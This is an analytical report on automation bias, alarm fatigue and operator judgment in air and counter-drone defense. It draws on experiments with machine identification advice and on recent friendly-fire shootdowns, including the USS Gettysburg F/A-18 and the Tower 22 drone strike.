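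Ding's account of the Vincennes adds another explanation. The display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive heights themselves during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar systems in Vietnam, had argued during development for an indicator that showed this. Even skeptical operators need the decisive facts in a form they can absorb quickly.

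### What applies to drone defense

Vane described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Guards at a base that rarely sees a hostile drone face the same problem. Shorter shifts and unannounced practice targets may help, though practice should include friendly drones and false tracks as well as attacks.

Counter-drone operators are also likely to see more false alarms than Patriot crews did, so they may start ignoring the system instead of trusting it too much. The same operator could do both, dismissing ordinary alarms but believing one that looks unusually convincing. The next section covers controlled experiments on how people check a machine's identification.

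The Tornado shootdown also shows the danger of displaying a weak inference as a definite label. The display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile but not that the classification rested on broad criteria and a missing IFF reply. Drone displays could show the evidence behind a label, such as "no friendly signal, rotor signature unclear", and how long that evidence has lasted. A missing reply deserves even less weight for small drones, since most friendly ones carry no IFF equipment.

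Batteries still need better connections to other units. The Defense Science Board warned that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone" on the battlefield. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* attributes wasted interceptors and a risk of fratricide in the 2026 war with Iran to national forces that could not share their tracks in real time. But sharing tracks helps only if they are correct, as the F/A-18 case shows.

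Counter-drone crews usually have more time to decide than Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile at three times the speed of sound covers three kilometers in about three seconds, while a quadcopter at 15 meters per second takes more than three minutes. When a small drone is far enough away, its speed alone does not justify automatic fire. Late detection can remove this advantage, and some attack drones fly much faster.

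Differences in cost and numbers weaken the comparison further. Patriot interceptors cost millions of dollars each, so commanders have a reason to limit their use. Jammers and guns are cheap to use repeatedly, so a counter-drone crew might fire more readily at doubtful targets. Large drone attacks can also involve far more targets than the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in Iraq, and one crew may be unable to examine each of them. This strengthens the case for automatic fire during a mass attack, but it does not justify leaving the system in that mode during the quiet weeks before one.

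## Experiments on how people check a machine's identification

In an experiment, researchers know the correct identification, decide when the machine will be wrong, and count how often people catch the error. After an accident like the Patriot shootdowns, investigators can only estimate what a better crew would have done.

### Aircraft identification with a machine's advice

The largest such experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the taper of an airplane's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the airplane was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

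In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions said that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. In fact, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it agreed with their first answer half the time, giving them little reason to switch in those rounds. If nearly all the switches followed a disagreement, participants changed their answer almost half the time when the adviser contradicted them.

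Taking the AI's advice may have been reasonable. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

Reliance on the AI also varied with knowledge of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. Their explanation is that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. The top of the curve is uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also an imperfect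 measure of excessive trust, because it includes people who used good advice to correct a mistake. The outcomes of the switches are more informative. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, about half of the switches by those who knew least about AI corrected an error and half created one, while nearly 70 percent of the switches by those who knew most corrected one.

### The same test with West Point cadets

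Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (2022).

The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the airplane to work out the answer. When the AI gave wrong advice, an estimated 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of civilians switched to the wrong answer. These rates understate the influence of the advice, because only participants whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent. If they did about as well in the test, wrong advice changed roughly one in nine of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the civilians'.

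Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, which remained after they adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. But the cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar, so the study cannot separate the effect of training from these other differences.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although that adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were reliable. Counter-drone crews may be in a similar position, since suppliers' performance claims often lack published evidence.

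The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust of the machine far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations to reach it. The count appears to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

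### When people cannot look again

People deferred much more in a simulated drone-strike task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot, which had told them that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

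| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid had no more influence than the same figure on a screen, and a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box persuaded people 65 percent of the time. A label on a radar display may be as persuasive as a talking adviser.

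Whether participants trusted the robot too much depends on what they could reasonably believe. They never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing, and they could not look at the symbol again. Deferring to a second observer is sensible when your own memory is poor and the observer seems competent. Participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who gave way to it had been less sure of their first answer. A counter-drone crew may be in the same position if they see a colored icon on the screen but have no access to the echo or image behind it.

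People may be more skeptical of a machine's moral advice than of its identification of objects. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. That study relied on what people wrote about their decisions, while Holbrook and colleagues recorded what people did, so the two results are compatible. An operator could think hard about whether shooting is justified and still accept without question that the object is a drone.

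In both the aircraft task and the drone-strike task, participants answered before seeing the machine's answer. Many real displays show the label immediately, so the operator has no chance to form a separate opinion. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reproduces this arrangement in virtual reality. Participants search for targets from the viewpoint of a small drone, and the aiming mark turns red for a target and blue for a non-target. In one condition, the color appears instantly and is right 78 percent of the time.

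### Complacency and automation bias

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer gives an answer, and that time pressure makes this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in settings such as military command, where conditions change quickly and the aid cannot be perfectly reliable.

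In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish automation bias from complacency. Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias affects decisions, leading to errors of commission (following wrong advice) and omission (failing to act because no alert came). For example, a guard who watches a gate camera while the drone display runs unattended is complacent, but if he studies the display and still approves a wrong label, he shows automation bias.

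Giving the guard fewer duties should reduce complacency but may not prevent automation bias, because a guard with nothing else to do may still believe a wrong label. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The cadets' results are more encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues measured only errors of commission, so their experiment does not show whether cadets would notice a drone that the system had missed.

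### What an independent check is worth

Suppose that a machine wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless tracks as hostile, and that a person must approve each engagement. Working independently, the person would wrongly approve 10 percent of those flags. The share of harmless tracks that gets past both is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$$

or 5 in every 1,000. If the person instead approves 80 percent of the wrong flags, the share is

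$$0.05 \times 0.80 = 4\%$$

or 40 in every 1,000. The machine alone would have let 50 through. The same person, with the same eyesight and authority, prevents nine-tenths of the mistakes in one case and one-fifth in the other.

The experiments help to show what lies between these cases. Let $h$ be the person's own error rate and $s$ the chance that the person gives way after reaching the opposite conclusion to the machine. The share of wrong flags approved is then

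$$h + (1-h)s$$

With $h$ at 10 percent, the rates of giving way measured or estimated above produce these results:

| Source of the rate | Chance of giving way | Wrong flags approved | Harmless tracks approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent person | 0% | 10% | 5 |
| West Point cadets (estimate) | 11% | 20% | 10 |
| Comparable civilians (estimate) | 35% | 42% | 21 |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 58% | 62% | 31 |
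| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 67% | 71% | 35 |

These figures are illustrations, since no one in the experiments was judging radar tracks. They do show that even a modest tendency to defer to the machine leads to many more mistaken approvals. The cadets were the most independent group, and their rate would still double the number of harmless tracks approved.

A person who never defers to the machine may still make the same mistakes as it does. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of security inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 X-ray images, which an expert then reviewed. Of the 25,192 harmless images, the model wrongly rejected 4,952 and the inspectors wrongly rejected 1,224. Both wrongly rejected the same 479 images, about twice the 241 or so expected if their errors were independent.

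That works out to a correlation of about 0.11, close to the 0.1 that cut precision by more than half in the earlier example of a radar and a camera. The inspectors wrongly rejected about 10 percent of the harmless images that the model had rejected, but under 4 percent of those it had cleared. Some images may be difficult for both the inspectors and the model, but the same pattern would appear if the inspectors saw the model's verdict first.

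The X-ray results also show a drawback of letting inspectors veto the model's rejections. If the model and the inspector both had to reject an image, false rejections would fall from 4,952 to 479. But the inspectors had cleared 840 dangerous images that the model caught, so missed dangerous images would rise from 339 to at least 1,179, out of 8,627. At an airport checkpoint, or a base under attack, the additional misses could do more harm than the false rejections avoided.

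### Ignoring the alarms

Operators at a quiet base would not go on approving 80 percent of the flags, because false alarms would far outnumber real ones and the operators would soon expect every alarm to be false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, it often starts when designers set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses nothing. Most of the alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or stop responding.

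The clearest numbers come from hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80 to 99 percent of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. Staff silence such alarms, disable them or answer them late. By the earlier estimate, the share of false alarms from the combined systems tested in Oslo would fall in the same range.

Researchers separate two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means feeling free to do something else when it is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues) examined the same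 distinction by tracking the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone. Some had an aid that was right 60 percent of the time and whose errors were mainly false alerts, while others had an equally reliable aid whose errors were misses.

Studies disagree about how false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. In a 2026 driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings that included false alarms whether the system's reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied more with more reliable warnings, and others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms could help, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A counter-drone crew that distrusts its alarms might likewise keep watching the sky,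 if it has enough people.

### From the laboratory to a drone crew

Most participants in these experiments were civilians, the cadets had not yet served as officers, and nobody was in danger. The sessions were short (the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes), so they could not reproduce the boredom of a long watch or the habits people form over months of using one machine.

Real consequences may make crews more careful than the participants were. Even in the simulation, participants were less willing to reverse a judgment that people were civilians than a judgment that they were enemies. Fatigue and fear could make crews less careful. Real classifiers are also right far more often than random advice, which may lead operators to check them less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate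 aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. In an experiment on planning healthy meals, such measures reduced excessive trust in the machine. But participants in the aircraft and drone-strike tasks had already committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, and many still abandoned it. A stronger procedure would record the operator's judgment before the label appears and, if the two disagree, require the crew to hold fire until a camera or another unit provides new evidence. The operator would also need to see the radar echo or image, because the machine's icon alone gives no basis for an independent judgment. A crew that detects a slow quadcopter early has time for these steps.

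## Aircraft shot down during drone and missile attacks

A crew watching a single quadcopter usually has minutes to check what it is. In a mass attack, slow drones and fast missiles may arrive together while friendly or civilian aircraft fly through the same airspace. Between December 2024 and March 2026, defenders facing such attacks hit five crewed aircraft: an Azerbaijani airliner, a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and three U.S. Air Force F-15Es. Thirty-eight people died, all of them on the airliner.

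### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On December 25, 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, while Ukrainian drones were in the air. The pilots reported two impacts and tried to make an emergency landing, according to Global Voices' *'Foreign metal objects' led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). The Embraer 190 crashed across the Caspian Sea near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

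The Kremlin first blamed a bird strike. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologized to Azerbaijan and acknowledged that Russian air defenses had been active, but did not accept responsibility, according to Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024). Kazakhstan leads the investigation because the aircraft crashed on its territory. In its preliminary report in February 2025, it blamed "foreign metal objects". The Transport Ministry went further in interim findings, covered in OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*, saying that parts of a warhead had presumably caused the damage. The ministry could not establish where the warhead came from.

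In October 2025, Putin told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that Russia had been tracking three drones that crossed its border that night, and that two Russian missiles had exploded perhaps ten meters from the airliner. He blamed technical malfunctions in the air-defense system and said the missiles might have self-destructed. In April 2026 the two governments settled the question of compensation. Their announcement, published by Azerbaijan as the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace.

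That phrase could cover a launcher that fired without a command, a missile that a crew aimed at a drone but that homed in on the airliner, or a crew that mistook the airliner for a drone. Russia has not said which of these happened. Putin's suggestion that the missiles self-destructed is weak evidence of a malfunction, because many anti-aircraft missiles are designed to explode close to the target and spray it with fragments. Two missiles self-destructing beside the same aircraft would also be quite a coincidence. The missiles were more likely tracking the airliner when they exploded, but that does not show whether a person had chosen it as the target.

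At least some Russian officials had the information to prevent the shot. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Grozny's airport, so air traffic controllers were expecting it, and the military was tracking the drones. If the authorities had closed the airspace or turned the flight back when the drones appeared, the airliner would have been safe even if the battery had made the same mistakes. In July 2025 the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published a statement attributed to the commander of the crew that operated the Pantsir-S1, a short-range air-defense system. The statement, which has not been officially confirmed, described poor visibility, bad communications and an order to fire given by phone. If it is genuine, a person ordered the shot and the launcher did not fire automatically.

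The settlement makes an official account of the crew's decision less likely. Azerbaijan had demanded an admission, compensation and punishment for those responsible, but has now dropped its demand for punishment, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* (2026). After the joint statement, Kazakhstan's ministry said it was still investigating and would publish a final report, according to Caucasian Knot, a news site on the region.

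### The USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18

The record is much fuller for the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an F/A-18F from its own carrier group over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation a year later. The ship's job was to coordinate air defense for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone.

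The problems began hours before the shot. The times below come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and are in GMT, three hours behind local time. At about 5 p.m. on December 21, the carrier launched strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the strikes, and the air wing's briefing on air defense had not gone to every unit involved. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9.

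The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to voice concern. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to a U.S. official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

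As the jets flew back, the Gettysburg lost several ways of recognizing them. Its IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks, showing outdated replies or omitting encrypted ones. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new team came on duty in the combat information center, where the crew directs the ship in combat, without knowing about the fault. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The Hawkeye radar plane overhead was also having radar problems.

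Sailors believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so they mistook two returning F/A-18s, which appeared on the screens as "unknown", for anti-ship cruise missiles.

At 11:25 p.m. the Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier. Its two aviators thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it struck. The cruiser fired at a second jet 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). It was about to fire at a third when someone aboard yelled "abort".

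Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. The crew of the targeted jet switched on the afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. According to AP (2025), the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. If AP is right, someone on the Gettysburg recognized the mistake within seconds of launch; otherwise, the crew survived because of the jet's speed and luck.

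### Who could have stopped it

The investigators blamed Hodges and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but they also found that people throughout the group had enough information and time to prevent it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

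Some of that information was displayed at the time. At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labeled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitors the fighting on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described further missed chances in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He based the essay on informants' accounts and wrote it before the Navy released its report. According to Eyer, one operator on the Gettysburg had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet, but the ship lost track of the jet during the helicopter landing and then labeled it a missile. Another operator recognized the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a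 button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not persist. The investigators later confirmed the reduced radar coverage and the IFF problems, which makes the rest of Eyer's account more credible, although the informants remain unnamed.

Eyer also explains that the admiral's staff was supervising the cruiser under "command by negation", in which a ship acts on its own judgment unless a superior objects. The staff was therefore in much the same position as a human on the loop, except that it was supervising people instead of a machine. The arrangement failed for the familiar reason that a shot goes ahead if the supervisor is slow or unsure.

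A software safeguard also failed. According to Eyer, an Aegis ship automatically sends an IFF challenge before launching a missile and will not fire at an aircraft that returns the encrypted friendly reply. Eyer writes that a software fault could delay these replies in the ship's own computers, and that nobody had told the crew about it. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined to cruisers, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

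The operators' ignorance of the fault matters because it changes what a missing reply means. Suppose that ten friendly jets are returning while one missile approaches, and that $q$ is the chance that a jet's reply fails to appear. On average, $10q$ jets and one missile then show no reply, and the missile makes up this share of them:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10q}$$

If IFF is working and only 1 percent of replies go missing, the share is 91 percent. If half go missing, it is 17 percent. The screen would look the same in both cases, so an operator who had not heard about the fault would be far too confident. These numbers are invented, but they show why a crew needs to know the condition of its IFF equipment as well as whether a track replied. The belief that all the jets had landed made things worse, because it implied that an unknown track could not be friendly. The crew could have checked by asking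 the carrier how many jets it had launched and how many had returned.

It is unclear how much fatigue contributed. Some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours, and the investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the team's grasp of events. But fatigue does not explain why the new team was unaware of the IFF fault, which somebody had failed to tell them about.

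The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough. It omits the IFF and Link 16 faults described in the investigation, so someone who read only the summary could conclude that better teamwork was the whole remedy. AP's account of the investigation puts more emphasis on poor training and overreliance on technology, which is close to Hawley's diagnosis of the Patriot crews.

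### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on March 2, 2026, days into the American and Israeli war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses that fired by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aviators ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the error.

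The phrase "air defenses" suggested a missile battery on the ground. Two days later The Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with the initial findings, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three F-15Es. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same and that Central Command's statement did not specify the type of weapon. The Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine may have spoken to the same people.

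Some physical evidence supports their version. TWZ (2026) cites video of one F-15E falling with its engines on fire and its vertical tails missing. Small air-to-air missiles fired from behind could cause such damage and would help explain why everyone survived. TWZ could not confirm the report and did not rule out a ground-launched missile.

If the report is right, a pilot fired on friendly aircraft three times. The pilot was under pressure, since several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace and one hit a base, killing six Americans. An F-15E is far larger and faster than a propeller-driven attack drone. Mistaking it for an Iranian jet is more understandable, because Central Command listed enemy aircraft among the attackers. The sun was up, and a pilot who fired short-range missiles may have been close enough to see the targets, but telling one fighter from another at several kilometers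 is difficult.

The error may also have begun with a controller on the ground. Controllers often direct fighter pilots to targets, and if one had already called the F-15Es hostile, the pilot may have been confirming that label instead of identifying the aircraft independently. The reports do not establish whether that happened, whether the Hornet sent an IFF challenge, or how much time separated the three launches. If the launches were a few seconds apart, the pilot had almost no chance to reconsider, but if they were a minute apart, the later shots would be much harder to excuse.

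The American crews may have been unable to help prevent the shootdown. TWZ explains that a target may get no warning of a heat-seeking missile, and that the crews may have ignored a Kuwaiti radar because Hornets were already hunting drones in the area. The Navy aviators over the Red Sea, by contrast, saw the missile coming.

Central Command said it was investigating and would release more information, but the public account of who fired still comes from unnamed officials who spoke in the first week. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* acknowledges that the cause may not be known soon. The lesson in its title is premature because no public evidence shows that software picked the targets, and the reported shooter was a person in an aircraft.

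### Two earlier airliners

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 even though its Aegis system and IFF equipment were working and its data about the airliner were largely sound. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but sailors misread the data and reported a descent. The crew also linked the airliner to a military IFF code, which American investigators thought had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's takeoff and its destruction, and they were fighting Iranian boats for much of that time.

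On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit was expecting retaliation, but Iran had left the airspace open to airliners. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that soldiers had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar. Its readings of direction were off by 107 degrees, so the airliner, which was climbing away from Tehran's main airport, seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The investigators said the operator tried and failed to reach the command center, then fired without the required permission. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine have criticized Iran's account as incomplete.

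### Would more automation have helped?

The Vincennes shootdown is the best case for giving machines more of the decision. The crew expected an attack and thought the climbing airliner was descending. A program that read its altitude directly would not have made that mistake. Software would also have been better than the Gettysburg's crew at keeping a record of a track's earlier friendly reply through a shift change and a gap in radar coverage.

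But these arguments support automating the checks, not the decision to fire. An automatic mode on the Gettysburg would have worked from the same radar tracks, the same missing IFF replies and possibly the same "missile" labels. It would probably have fired at the two jets just as the crew did, and perhaps at the third, since the person who shouted "abort" would have had to intervene faster. Near Tehran, a computer using the misaligned radar would have calculated the same wrong course for the airliner and, if set to fire on its own, would not have needed permission, a requirement the operator ignored. If a malfunction brought down Flight 8243, as Putin suggested, that is a reason to trust such systems less.

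The competing explanation, that people judge badly when they have no independent information, fits Flight 752 closely. The operator had one sensor, which was wrong, and no contact with anyone who could correct it. The explanation fits the Vincennes poorly because the correct altitude was available on the ship. The Gettysburg falls in between, because evidence independent of the ship's faulty IFF existed in the jets' cockpits, on the carrier and apparently on the cruiser itself, but did not reach Hodges in time or in a form strong enough to change the decision. A second source of information therefore helps only if someone notices it, reports it aloud and has the power to stop the shot.

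These cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because they were all chosen for ending with an aircraft being hit. Investigators have not published how often crews correctly recognized a friendly aircraft or held fire. A chart in the Gettysburg investigation lists more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on Navy forces before the ship's error, which gives a rough idea of how many decisions that did not end in such an error are missing from the comparison. A fair test would run recordings of both ordinary and disastrous nights through an automatic system and count how often it would have fired on friendly aircraft and how often it would have missed real threats.

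Software that isn't allowed to fire could still warn the crew when IFF replies stop arriving from aircraft known to be friendly, or count the friendly aircraft still in the air. It could also block a shot whenever any connected unit has marked the track as friendly, until someone resolves the disagreement. Under that rule, the friendly symbols that the lawyer saw on the Gettysburg might have halted the engagement. But a friendly label can be wrong too. If the software transferred a returning jet's label to a cruise missile flying close behind it, the ship would hold its fire while the missile approached. At 250 meters per second, a missile covers 23 kilometers in the 92 seconds between the Gettysburg's two shots.

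## The Tower 22 attack and the cost of not firing

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. Drones that nobody shot at killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, in January 2024 and six at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait in March 2026.

### Unseen, dismissed or taken for a friend

Tower 22 stands near the point where Jordan, Syria and Iraq meet. About 350 troops lived there and supported the American garrison at al-Tanf, 13 miles away in Syria. At about 5:35 a.m. on January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit their sleeping quarters. It killed William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett and wounded more than 70 others.

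The day after the attack, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan*, cited two unnamed officials who said the defenders may have let the drone pass because an American drone was returning at the same time. The Pentagon would not confirm this. About a week later, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, reported that the military now thought the drone had flown too low for radar to detect.

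The Army's full investigation contradicts the second explanation and gives little support to the first. The Washington Post (2025) obtained less than half of its more than 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team was following an American drone as it finished a surveillance flight. A minute later the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept watching the American drone, with the base's powerful camera trained on it, as it came in to land, and four minutes later the attack drone struck.

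The radar detected an object, and the investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess" it. The returning drone mattered mainly because it held everyone's attention. The attackers may have timed the strike for the landing, which would fit Watling and Bronk's account of a drone imitating American flights. But the crew never examined the object, so the attack did not require them to mistake it for an American drone.

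Members of the watch team told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They recalled two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The published findings do not establish whether one of these was the drone or whether the team overlooked a third object.

### What the base had, and what the crew decided

| Equipment | What it contributed |
|---|---|
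| Radar | Showed an unknown object about four minutes before impact, but could not classify it |
| Camera | Followed the American drone |
| Several jammers | Were the base's only counter-drone weapons |
| Guns and missiles | None that could shoot down a drone |
| Alarm to take cover | Sounded only after the explosion |

Some early reports listed a Coyote, a small interceptor missile, but the Army did not confirm it. The Intercept's *American Base in Jordan Where Drone Killed 3 U.S. Troops* (2024) quotes an airman who said the base's TPS-75 radar, a 1960s design, was broken 80 percent of the time he served there. Investigators did not specify in their published findings which radar picked up the object.

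Commanders had made some of the decisive choices months earlier. Army Central, which runs Army operations in the Middle East, had refused Tower 22 a system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. Army Central also refused the base a better radar. Officials rated Tower 22 a lower risk because nearly all the attacks had been in Iraq and Syria.

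About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a report that militias were discussing an attack on social media platforms. The second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant." An enlisted soldier was in charge of the shift instead of an officer, and the crew did not feel they had full authority to make important decisions. They were also worn out from 12-hour shifts. The Army later cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and added training.

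Jamming might not have worked. Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight* collects lessons from the American brigade that defended bases in Iraq and Syria during those months. The brigade's soldiers found that jammers worked best against small radio-controlled drones, while guns and missiles worked better against attack drones that followed a programmed route.

An alarm would probably have saved lives. The same brigade found that its bunkers protected everyone inside them, even from direct hits. At Tower 22, the deputy base commander woke to a low rumble a split second before the impact, according to *The Hometown Heroes of Tower 22* (Sheely, 2024).

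Sounding an alarm also requires much less evidence than firing, because a mistaken alarm disturbs the sleep of 350 people, whereas a mistaken missile can kill a pilot. The crew therefore did not have to establish that the object was hostile before sending people to shelter. They could not sound the alarm for every unknown object, though, because people would soon stop taking shelter if there were 80 false alarms a day, the rate Ahmad and colleagues' classifier would have produced.

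Filtering tracks by speed and heading would remove many of those alarms. The brigade's crews reported each track's bearing, altitude, range and speed, which helped them distinguish birds, balloons, attack drones and friendly aircraft. Few birds fly level at 40 meters per second. An object approaching at that speed from almost ten kilometers away arrives in about four minutes, so "too far away" is a poor reason to ignore it.

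### An all-clear at Port Shuaiba

On March 1, 2026, the second day of the war with Iran, soldiers at a command post in the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba were sheltering from a missile attack. A loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38 a.m., and they took off their helmets and went back to work. About 20 minutes later, a drone came through the roof. In the CBS News report *Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account*, survivors said the all-clear came at around 9:15 and the strike about half an hour later.

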